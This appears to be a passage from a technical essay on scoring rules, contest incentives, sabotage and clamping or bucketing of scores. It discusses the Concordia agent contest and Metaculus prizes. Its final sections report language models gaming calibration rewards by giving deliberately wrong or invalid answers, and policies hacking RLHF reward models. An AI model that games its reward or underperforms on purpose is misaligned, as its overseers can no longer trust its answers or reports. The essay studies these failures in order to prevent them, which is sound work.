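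Economists describe the same calculation in their work on sabotage, which means a costly action that damages a rival's performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey this literature. In their basic model, the winner receives w₁, each loser receives the smaller prize w₂, and contestant i has a probability pᵢ of winning:

Expected payoff = w₂ + pᵢ · (w₁ − w₂) − cost of effort and sabotage

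A contestant increases its sabotage until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain, which is the rise in pᵢ multiplied by the gap between the prizes. If the gap is $1,000, the contestant will pay up to $10 for an act of sabotage that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. When the opportunity costs nothing, as in Oesterheld's case, the contestant will take it for any rise in pᵢ.

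In contests with three or more participants, the strongest usually attract the most sabotage, because when one rival is almost certain to beat all the others, only that rival's performance affects whether a contestant wins. Strong contestants who expect this may decide not to enter, or may avoid taking an early lead. An experimenter who wants to find the best agent could therefore discourage it.

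### Evidence on sabotage

Field data are scarce because people rarely record sabotage, but the studies in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey mostly suggest that competition encourages it. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that they helped their colleagues less when their pay depended on relative performance. In judo world championships, Balafoutas and colleagues found more penalised obstructive moves against higher-ranked fighters. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. The fouls are more convincing evidence of sabotage than the extra defenders, because defending is a normal part of football.

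Competitors can also sabotage each other when they evaluate each other's work. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, participants gave their competitors' work less credit than it deserved, which reduced the incentive to work. Academic conferences that rank papers within a field face this problem when the reviewers are also authors. Oesterheld notes that the obvious solution, never assigning reviewers a paper that competes with their own, resembles his. An experimenter who asks agents to grade each other can assign the grading the same way.

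Removing the prize may not be enough to prevent sabotage, because people, at least, can be motivated simply by learning their rank. Charness and colleagues paid participants a fixed wage, so nobody earned more by outperforming the others. Participants worked harder when told their relative performance. But when they could also pay to damage each other's results, some did, and effort fell well below that of the group given feedback without this option.

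The most common proposal is to narrow the gap between the prizes, which makes sabotage less worthwhile but also weakens the incentive to do good work. Drago and Turnbull therefore suggest not holding a tournament where sabotage is a serious threat. An experimenter who can measure quality independently has less need for a tournament, because she can reward each agent for its own score.

### The Concordia contest

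These problems arose in the 2024 Concordia contest, a competition between language-model agents held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as the code for memory and for processing observations.

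The agents played text-based games in five settings: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and taking part in a reality show built around games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers classified strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance. Their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players in the scenario that follow jointly cooperative strategies.

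The entrants first played scenarios they had not seen during development, alongside background players written by the organisers. The entrant was in the minority in "visitor" scenarios, while copies of it were in the majority in "resident" scenarios. Raw scores were not comparable between scenarios, so the organisers ranked the entrants with Elo, a rating system from chess that turns pairwise comparisons into a single scale. The best five or six agents (the paper gives both numbers) then played each other to decide the winner.

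The first stage largely passes Oesterheld's test. An entrant played against background players and copies of itself, neither of which competed with it for a place, so it gained nothing by harming them. This resembles his two-group tournament, with the organisers supplying the second group. The final does not pass, because the finalists played each other and were so few that every opponent was a relevant rival.

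Two features probably limited the damage. If a score depends on how many players cooperate, an agent that disrupts cooperation lowers its own score too. Each team also submitted the same agent for both stages, so an agent that gave up some of its own score to harm others would have been less likely to reach the final. Neither feature rules out harmful actions that leave the agent's own score unchanged.

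The results do not show whether any team designed its agent to act spitefully. Smith and colleagues list selfish decisions and losing track of the task among the common failures, but they often attribute these failures to the limits of the underlying model. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Three other ranking methods picked the same top three as Elo. This agreement makes the ranking more credible as a summary of the matches, but it does not change the incentive for spite, since all the methods ranked agents that had played each other.

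Splitting six finalists into two groups would leave each finalist with only three opponents. In such a small final, it would be better to use more background players, or agents from an earlier contest, and never match the finalists against each other.

### Why winner-takes-all prizes reward exaggeration

A prize for the top places can also change what agents report, even if they cannot harm each other. In an example from Oesterheld, one strategy has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores 0 and comes last. Another reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The first averages 10 points, but it is the better choice if only the top three win a prize.

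Forecasters can take risks by exaggerating their probabilities. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed this problem for two forecasters and a single event, where each forecaster wanted both a good score under a proper rule and a bonus for beating the other. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) summarise the result in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*: forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

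Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.91 lowers her expected score by only 0.012. A bonus of more than about 0.02 points for winning is therefore enough to make her exaggerate, provided she can guess what her rival will report.

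Some competitors do make such guesses. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He later explained that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, and searched for the forecast with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organiser of such a contest receives forecasts that are not honest, and the competitors waste effort on predicting each other.

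A small misreport can win more often than an extreme one. Suppose three forecasters compete to be closest to a quantity, knowing only that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster who moves to just below 0.5 is closest whenever the result is lower, and so wins almost half the time. A forecaster who moves to 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

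Any rule that picks the winner without using chance has this problem. With one event and the other agents' reports fixed, a report can win in both outcomes, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports but only these four patterns, so some different reports must share a pattern. An agent whose belief matches one of those reports does just as well by submitting another with the same pattern. Witkowski and colleagues extend this argument to any number of events and conclude that no deterministic competition can make honesty strictly the best choice.

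### A lottery that rewards honest reports

Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. With a strictly proper rule S whose scores lie between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score, agent i wins the lottery for an event with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) · [S(rᵢ, x) − average score of the others]

The expression in brackets is the relative score Rᵢ, so the formula simplifies to fᵢ = (1 + Rᵢ)/n. Each agent starts with an equal chance of 1/n, and its relative score raises or lowers that chance. Relative scores never fall below −1 here, so no chance is negative. The relative scores add up to zero, so the chances add up to one.

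| Agent | Chance of winning | Chance if A helps C to report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| B | 34.7% | 30.7% |
| C | 26.7% | 34.7% |

The lottery is truthful for the same reason as the relative score. It also removes the problem of risk aversion, because with a single prize an agent can only win or lose, so it can only want a higher chance of winning. But the agents' interests still conflict, because their chances of winning must add up to one. In the earlier example, if the event happens, helping C lowers A's chance of winning by four percentage points.

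Dividing each score by the total would distort reports, as it does when Lambert and colleagues' pot is divided in proportion to stake times score. In that example the agent gained by moderating its report, but an agent can also gain by exaggerating. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and its rival always reports 1. The agent wins 71% of the time if it reports honestly and 74% if it reports 0.8. Its score matters if the event happens, because the rival then has a perfect score. Otherwise the rival scores 0 and the agent wins with almost any report, so it loses little by exaggerating.

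The lottery encourages honest reports, but the best agent often loses because no agent's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 5% with 40 agents. The simplest extension to several events averages each agent's chances over the events and draws one winner, but the same limit applies. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate agent wins approaches 100%.

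This version is truthful only if learning about one event would not change the agents' beliefs about another. It can also need many events for the better agent to win reliably. An agent loses 0.05 in expected quadratic score when its report is 0.22 away from the true probability. If two agents' expected scores differ by that amount, the better one wins each lottery with a probability of 0.525 and would need roughly 1,100 events to win overall 95% of the time.

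Honest reports may not be worth this drawback if the experimenter only wants a good average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite later work by Lichtendahl and co-authors, who found that in a standard model a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can make use of honest reports. This is a good reason to collect honest reports and make any adjustments afterwards, so that the experimenter knows how much she has adjusted them.

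### Hedging by the best forecaster

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasters can gain from strategic reports in an ordinary contest, in which the highest total wins, even over a large number of questions. For example, a forecaster who is far ahead may gain by hedging, which means reporting less confidence than they have. Many organisers keep this kind of contest because they expect a large number of questions to make strategic reports pointless.

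For example, an informed agent might know which outcome of each of ten independent events has a probability of 0.8. Its rivals know nothing and report 0.5 every time, which guarantees them a quadratic score of 0.75 per event. If the informed agent always gives the likelier outcome a probability of r, it beats them when that outcome occurs in more than (r + 0.5)/2 of the events.

| Report r | Expected score per event | Expected outcomes needed to win | Chance of winning |
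|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.840 | 7 of 10 | 88% |
| 0.65 (hedged) | 0.818 | 6 of 10 | 97% |

Hedging lowers the agent's average score but makes it less variable, which protects the lead. With a hundred events, the honest agent would already win more than 99.9% of the time. Hedging could raise that only slightly, but an agent that cares only about winning would still do it.

Monroe and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the rivals need not report exactly 0.5. Write p for the probability of the less likely outcome, and p* for the hedged report halfway between p and one half. Let ε be the largest typical distance (the root mean square over all m events) between the agents' reports and their beliefs. The theorem requires

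m ≥ 21

p < 1/2 − (2√2/√m) · (1 − 2/√m)

0 < ε < 1/2 − √(p*(1 − p*)) − 2/√m

Under these conditions, the informed agent always does better by reporting p* than by reporting anything within ε of its belief. So there is no equilibrium (a situation in which every agent is already doing its best against the others) where all agents report within ε of their beliefs. The last condition is demanding, because for p = 0.1 no ε satisfies it until there are about 2,300 events. As the number of events grows further, the limit on ε approaches 0.042. Even a very long contest therefore does not guarantee honest reports, but the departure from honesty that the theorem guarantees is fairly small.

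The same paper gives conditions under which two competitors will be approximately honest. Each must be uncertain about the difference between their scores on every event, and that difference must vary smoothly. The standard deviation of the total difference must be at least 4, whatever the agent reports. Neither agent may expect to be far ahead or behind, which roughly means a chance of winning between 20% and 80%. In a close contest like this, each extra point raises the chance of winning by about the same amount, so an agent that wants to win also wants to maximise its expected score.

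These conditions can conflict. If two agents report 0.6 and 0.8 on events with a true probability of 0.7, the standard deviation reaches 4 only after nearly 500 events. Over that many events, even a modest difference in skill can put one agent far ahead. The proof also covers only two competitors. With more, each has to beat all the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate, as some contest winners have done. They recommend showing competitors less of the leaderboard, so that fewer know whether they are far ahead or behind.

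### The prize rule at Metaculus

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in a way that avoids a single winner. It adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, which compare the forecaster with everyone else on the same question, to obtain a total T. A forecaster with a negative total receives nothing. The others share the prize in proportion to the square of their totals:

Share of the prize = Tᵢ² / (sum of T² over all forecasters with a positive total)

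If a tournament divides its prize money in proportion to squared total scores, counting negative totals as zero, three forecasters who finish with 600, 300 and −900 receive 80%, 20% and nothing. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast every question and to forecast early, and claims that the method is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

The claim needs that condition because squaring rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 100 has a square of 10,000. An even chance of 0 or 200 has the same average total, but an average square of 20,000. Paying zero for negative totals further encourages risk, since a forecaster whose total is already zero loses no payment if it falls further.

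How far this distorts a report depends on the forecaster's total. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, while everyone else reports 0.5. The forecaster already knows their total from the other questions, and their share of the prize is small enough to grow in proportion to T². Their best report is then:

| Total from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 (the highest that Metaculus allows) |
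| 600 | 0.735 |
| 6,000 | 0.703 |

The claim holds up well for a forecaster who expects a large positive total, because a single question changes that total by only a small percentage, and the squared total is almost a straight line over such a small range. This is an advantage over a winner-takes-all contest, where a tiny difference in score can decide the whole prize. If the others' totals stay fixed, the incentive to take risks reverses for a forecaster whose share exceeds a quarter of the prize, which gives that forecaster a slight reason to hedge.

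The claim is weakest for forecasters who expect to finish near or below zero. There are usually many of them, because Peer scores add up to zero. Someone who expects a negative total can win money only through unusual luck, and exaggerating their forecasts makes such a win more likely. Adding questions makes the expected prize very small but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Even a proper version would leave the forecasters in competition. The total prize is fixed, so a rival's improvement reduces a forecaster's share in two ways, by lowering the forecaster's Peer scores and by raising the rival's share. Metaculus also sets a minimum payment. For tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, it pays no prize below $50 and gives the money to forecasters with higher scores. A forecaster on course for $45 would receive nothing, and so has a reason to take a risk on the last few questions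 that they would not have under the formula alone.

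## Clamping the score and clamping the report

When Metaculus pays nothing for a negative total, it is clamping the total at zero. Clamping means replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit, and machine-learning papers usually call it clipping. Experimenters often want such limits because they have a budget and can't easily collect money from participants who score below zero. They may also want to stop one very bad score from dominating a total. On yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the worst possible Baseline score is −897 and the average is +13, so one worst-case score cancels 69 average ones. In training, rewards of very different sizes can make learning unstable, so developers try to keep them on one scale. Corrections for unreliable answers, which a later section covers, can also push scores outside their usual range.

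An experimenter can clamp the score after calculating it, or clamp the report before calculating the score. The choice affects whether honest reporting is still an agent's best strategy.

### A floor under the logarithmic score

Suppose the experimenter uses the logarithmic score but replaces anything below −2 by −2. An agent that believes rain has a probability of 0.8 compares an honest report with a report of 1:

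Honest report: 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.500

Report of 1: 0.8·ln 1 + 0.2·(−2) = −0.400

The floor limits the agent's loss to 2, so the agent does better to claim certainty, even though the second report would risk a score of minus infinity without the floor.

The floor first takes effect at a report of 0.865, which scores −2 if it stays dry. It also affects agents with less extreme beliefs, because they can still choose a report beyond that point. An honest agent with belief p expects a score of p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), while a report of 1 gives it an expected score of −2·(1 − p). Reporting 1 is better once p exceeds about 0.69. Agents with beliefs between 0.31 and 0.69 therefore report honestly, and all others report 0 or 1. An experimenter who receives a report of 1 can't tell whether the agent's belief was 0.7 or 0.99.

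A lower floor does less damage. At −5, agents are honest up to a belief of about 0.982, and the floor binds at 0.993.

A floor at the level of chance is much worse. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 always scores 0.75, and an experimenter might reward only the part of a score above that. An agent that reports a chance of rain above 0.5 then receives nothing if the day is dry, and receives more for a higher report if it rains. If the agent thinks rain is more likely than not, its best report is therefore 1, even if its belief is only 0.51. The rule is no longer strictly proper, and the report reveals only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

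A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the experimenter caps the quadratic score at 0.96, every report of 0.8 or more gets the same score when it rains, but higher reports still score worse when it stays dry. An agent that believes the chance of rain is 0.9 therefore does best by reporting 0.8.

### Clamping the report instead

The experimenter could instead leave the logarithmic score alone and treat any report above 0.865 as 0.865, and any report below 0.135 as 0.135. The worst possible score is still −2. For an agent with a belief of 0.8, the expected scores are:

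| Report | No clamp | Score floored at −2 | Report clamped to 0.135–0.865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.526 | −0.526 | −0.526 |
| 0.8 | **−0.500** | −0.500 | **−0.500** |
| 0.9 | −0.545 | −0.484 | −0.516 |
| 0.95 | −0.640 | −0.441 | −0.516 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | **−0.400** | −0.516 |

A floor on the score removes the extra penalty for an extreme report that turns out wrong, but keeps the extra reward for one that turns out right. Clamping the report removes both, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

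Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that this works for any strictly proper rule on a yes-or-no event. Suppose the experimenter clamps reports to the range from a to b, and write z for the value that she actually scores. Under a strictly proper rule, the agent's expected score rises as z approaches its belief p from either side, and is highest at z = p. There are two cases:

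- If p lies between a and b, an honest report gives z = p, and every other report gives a lower expected score.
- If p is above b, the agent can't get z any closer to p than b. Every report from b upwards gives z = b, including the honest one, so they all share the highest expected score. The same argument applies below a.

An honest report therefore always earns the highest possible expected score, so the clamped rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because an agent whose belief is beyond the limit can give any report beyond the limit on that side without lowering its expected score.

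For the logarithmic score, clamping reports to between 0.135 and 0.865 gives the same results as clamping scores to between −2 and −0.145. Honesty therefore breaks down in the earlier example because the score has a floor but no matching ceiling. An experimenter who has to clamp scores can do so safely by setting the two limits to the scores that a single report, such as 0.865, would receive when right and when wrong.

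Flores and colleagues wanted a way to judge forecasts that people use to make decisions. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to a patient whose risk of breast cancer exceeds some threshold, but guidelines put this threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. A forecast of 5% and one of 50% lead to the same decision at every threshold in that range, so a clamped score treats them alike. Clamping can change which model scores best. One model had a Brier score of 0.0415, clearly worse than its competitors' 0.0263 (lower is better), but it had the best clamped score, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

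Metaculus clamps reports by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. This keeps Baseline scores between −897 and +99.9. A forecaster who believes 99.99% has to enter 99.9%, which lowers their score by about a tenth of a point on average. More seriously, the site can't distinguish a forecaster who believes the chance is one in a thousand from someone who believes it is one in a million. An experimenter who studies rare disasters would need wider limits.

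For continuous quantities, Metaculus adds a small uniform distribution to every forecast, so that no outcome has a density of zero. This also prevents infinite losses, but it changes moderate reports as well as extreme ones. If an experimenter scored 0.01 + 0.98·r instead of the report r on a yes-or-no question, an agent who believes the probability is 0.8 would report 0.806 to compensate. The distortion is small, and the experimenter could avoid it by showing agents the adjusted forecast before they submit it.

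### Rules that are already bounded

The quadratic score needs no clamp, because it is strictly proper and always lies between 0 and 1. If the experimenter wants payments between $0 and $10, she can multiply the score by 10 without changing the best report.

The quadratic score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. An agent that believes a disaster has a probability of 0.001 but reports 0 loses only one millionth of a point on average, whereas under the logarithmic score it would risk an infinite loss. The quadratic score is the simpler choice for most experiments, but a logarithmic score with clamped reports is more suitable when small probabilities matter.

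In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) study bounded proper rules, which include the quadratic score but not the logarithmic one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, rain follows 70% of its forecasts of 0.7. Foster and Hart prove that a forecasting method that is calibrated by the quadratic measure is also calibrated by every other bounded proper rule, so the choice among these rules doesn't matter much to an experimenter who only wants to check calibration. It matters more when comparing forecasters. In one of their examples, two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, and one does at least as well as the other under the quadratic score but worse under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule.

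### Clamping does not remove rivalry

In the running example, the relative scores of A, B and C were 0.16, 0.04 and −0.20. If the experimenter clamps them at zero, they become 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which add up to 0.20. The scores are no longer zero-sum, but A still gains when B does worse. If B had reported 0.5 instead of 0.7, A's score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.24.

The clamp leaves A with its incentive for rivalry but changes C's position. B's mistake would lift C from −0.20 to −0.12, but both count as zero, so C gains nothing from it. However, C now has a reason to exaggerate its report. Suppose C believes the probability is 0.5 and can guess that the others will report 0.9 and 0.7. If C reports honestly, it receives 0 if the event happens, because its score is below zero, and 0.40 if it doesn't, for an expected 0.20. If C reports 0 instead, it still receives 0 if the event happens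 but 0.65 if it doesn't, for an expected 0.325.

Clamping the reports before calculating relative scores avoids the second problem. It also limits how much an agent can gain from a rival's mistake. At Metaculus, for example, Peer scores can't exceed 691 on a yes-or-no question. But the scores still add up to zero, and each agent still scores higher when the others do badly.

When agents are scored independently, neither kind of clamp creates rivalry, but an agent has no reason to improve beyond the limit. Suppose an agent's belief is 0.9, and further research would move it to 0.87 three times out of four and to 0.99 otherwise. Under the plain logarithmic score, the research would raise the agent's expected score by about 0.02. If the experimenter clamps reports at 0.865, all these beliefs count as 0.865, so the research would not raise the expected score at all. The limits should therefore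 lie outside the range in which the experimenter wants agents to work harder. Stepped payments, discussed in the next section, create the same problem inside that range.

### Reward clipping in Atari agents

Reward clipping became common in machine learning through work on video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents with the same method and settings on seven games whose scores differed greatly in size. During training, every positive reward counted as 1, every negative reward counted as −1, and zero stayed 0. This made it easier to use one learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, for all the games. The paper acknowledged that an agent trained this way can't tell a large reward from a small one.

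van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that the agent then learns to maximise how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns 1, the same as any smaller reward. Suppose one move earns 10 points for certain, and another has a 10% chance of earning 1,600. The second is worth 160 points on average. After clipping, the first is worth 1 and the second 0.1, so the agent learns to prefer the first. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that clipping can hide information about the state of the game, because rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations.

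van Hasselt and colleagues propose leaving the rewards alone and rescaling the values that the network has to predict. Their method, Pop-Art, subtracts a running mean from these values and divides by a running standard deviation. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. They report that this replaced clipping without reducing overall performance. Later agents mostly took another route. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Agent57 and several other large systems instead applied a function that compresses large values, so that a larger reward still counted for more.

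Clipping worked well enough in Atari because collecting rewards frequently is usually a good way to get a high score. An experimenter who clips agents' scores needs a similar reason to think the size of an error doesn't matter.

### Bounded rewards for language models

Since 2025, several groups have used scoring rules to train language models to state how confident they are. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards a model with the logarithmic score of its stated confidence that its answer is correct. The method clamps the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This is a clamp on the report, and the paper notes the usual drawback that the model can't learn to distinguish confidences beyond the limits.

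A model that chooses its own answer can also control whether the answer is right. If its only reward is for accurate confidence, it can give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence of q, their reward is

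Reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give its best answer. With the logarithmic score in place of the quadratic one, the expected reward is p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

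Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task, in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave invalid answers almost every time and had an accuracy of 0, with perfect calibration. The one trained with the quadratic score reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, the difference was much smaller:

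| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness + quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The quadratic score removed most of this error with almost no loss of accuracy. The logarithmic score did slightly worse but did not collapse, so a flaw in the incentives doesn't always show up in training.

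Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a bounded score is not enough by itself. If the quadratic penalty has twice the weight of the correctness reward, the expected reward for an honest attempt with probability of success p is 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the texts needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty, and the probability of success below which a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

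| Reward added to correctness | Deliberate error pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Quadratic, weight 1 | never | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic, weight 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

In relative terms, accuracy fell most on the hard questions, as expected of a model that gives up when it is unlikely to succeed. On one set of mathematics problems, the second and third of these added rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another set, the double-weighted quadratic score barely reduced it. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed.

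Their results also suggest how to make the logarithmic score safe. At a weight of 0.19, the model gains from a deliberate error only when it has almost no chance of being right. Clamping the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove that incentive. They trace the idea to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described in 1966. The range can be this wide only because the weight is low. At full weight, the limits would have to be about 0.27 and 0.73, and the model could no longer express much confidence or doubt.

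Developers also limit rewards that don't come from ground truth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of limiting this reward, using Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Without any limit, the reward kept rising while the responses got worse. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the problem. But when the reward was clamped to within one standard deviation of its running average, another language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in 0% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. This is probably because the limits rise with the average, so they never stop the reward from growing.

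The most successful method subtracted the reward of a reference response and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. Its responses won 70.8% of comparisons. The references came from the starting model, so the method didn't make agents compete.

However, an experimenter shouldn't apply a sigmoid to a proper score, because it can distort the probabilities that agents report. A reward model's score doesn't have this problem because it involves no reported probability. The sigmoid of the logarithmic score is q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the agent gave to what happened. This reward is bounded and smooth, but an agent with a belief of 0.7 does best to report 0.81, and one with a belief of 0.8 or more does best to report 1.

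## Bucketing the score and bucketing the report

Clamping flattens a scoring rule at its ends, while bucketing flattens it everywhere except at a few jumps, as when a teacher converts marks out of 100 into grades. Experimenters like stepped payments because they are easy to explain. In *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, Wu (2024) describes the simplest possible contract as one that pays a fixed prize if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. Steps also tolerate small errors, and a lead of 0.001 points, which may be pure luck, usually earns nothing extra.

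As with clamping, the experimenter can apply the steps to the score or to the report, and the choice affects honesty.

### Rounding accuracy into steps

Suppose she gives full marks for a squared error of up to 0.04, half marks for one of up to 0.25, and nothing beyond that. An agent with a belief of 0.7 can expect the following:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected score |
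|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | **0.70** |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | **0.70** |

The honest report, 0.7, is the worst in the table, and no belief makes it the best report. If the event happens, any report above 0.5 and below 0.8 earns half marks, while a report of 0.8 earns full marks. Both earn nothing if the event doesn't happen. Every agent with a belief above one half therefore reports 0.8 or more, so the experimenter learns only which outcome each agent thinks more likely, even though the score has three grades.

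The steps themselves are not at fault. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that any payment for "it happened" that never falls as the report rises can form half of a proper rule, and this includes a staircase. The experimenter has to choose the payment for "it didn't happen" to match. At a threshold t, an agent with belief t should be indifferent between the two steps, so

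t · (gain if the event happens) = (1 − t) · (loss if it does not)

In the example, an agent that crosses 0.8 gains 0.5 if the event happens, so it should lose 2 if the event doesn't happen. An agent that crosses 0.5 should lose 0.5 if the event doesn't happen. If the experimenter pays 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three steps when the event happens, she can pay 2.5, 2 and 0 when it doesn't. An agent with a belief of 0.7 then expects 0.75, 0.95 and 0.70 from the three steps, so it does best on the middle step, which contains its belief.

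Rounding accuracy can work when agents estimate a quantity instead of a probability. In Wu's model, an agent pays to measure an unknown number, and more precise measurements cost more. If the measurement errors are symmetric and most likely to be small, a fixed-width window around the report is most likely to contain the true value when the agent reports its honest estimate. Wu shows that, for common error distributions such as the normal, paying a prize when such a window contains the true value also induces the highest precision that a fixed budget can buy.

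The width of the tolerance matters, though. With normal errors and a tolerance of one degree, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 degrees raises the chance of the prize from 68% to 95%, but halving it again adds less than five percentage points. The argument also fails when beliefs are lopsided. If an agent believes a repair has a 60% chance of taking two days and a 40% chance of taking ten, its average estimate is 5.2 days, but with a tolerance of one day it does best to report 2.

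### Letting the agent choose the bucket

For a yes-or-no event, the experimenter can ask for a bucket directly and attach payments to each answer:

| Answer | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected score with belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Uncertain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 1 | 0 | p |

"Likely" beats "uncertain" when p is above 0.75, and "unlikely" beats it when 1 − p is above 0.75, or p is below 0.25. Each agent therefore does best by naming the bucket that contains its belief. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.75 from "uncertain" and only 0.70 from "likely". As with clamped reports, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 lead to the same answer.

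The experimenter can build such a rule for any set of thresholds by treating each one as the price of a ticket. A ticket with price t pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Naming a bucket means buying every ticket whose threshold lies below it. If w is the number of tickets on offer at price t, buying them adds

w · (1 − t) if the event happens, and −w · t if it does not

The expected gain is w · (p − t), which is positive exactly when the agent's belief p is above the threshold t. An agent that names the bucket containing its belief therefore buys exactly the tickets with positive expected gain.

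With one ticket each at 0.25 and 0.75, the payments for "unlikely", "uncertain" and "likely" are 0, 0.75 and 1 if the event happens, and 0, −0.25 and −1 if it does not. Adding 1 to every payment in the second case gives the table above. An amount of this kind, which depends only on the outcome, never changes the best answer. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the same steps give four buckets, and dividing by 1.5 brings the payments into the range from 0 to 1:

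| Bucket | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

An agent loses little by choosing the wrong bucket when its belief is near a boundary. In the three-bucket rule, an agent with a belief of 0.74 that answers "likely" loses 0.01 on average. The experimenter can raise w at a threshold where she needs agents to be careful, for example because she will act on the forecast only if it exceeds that value.

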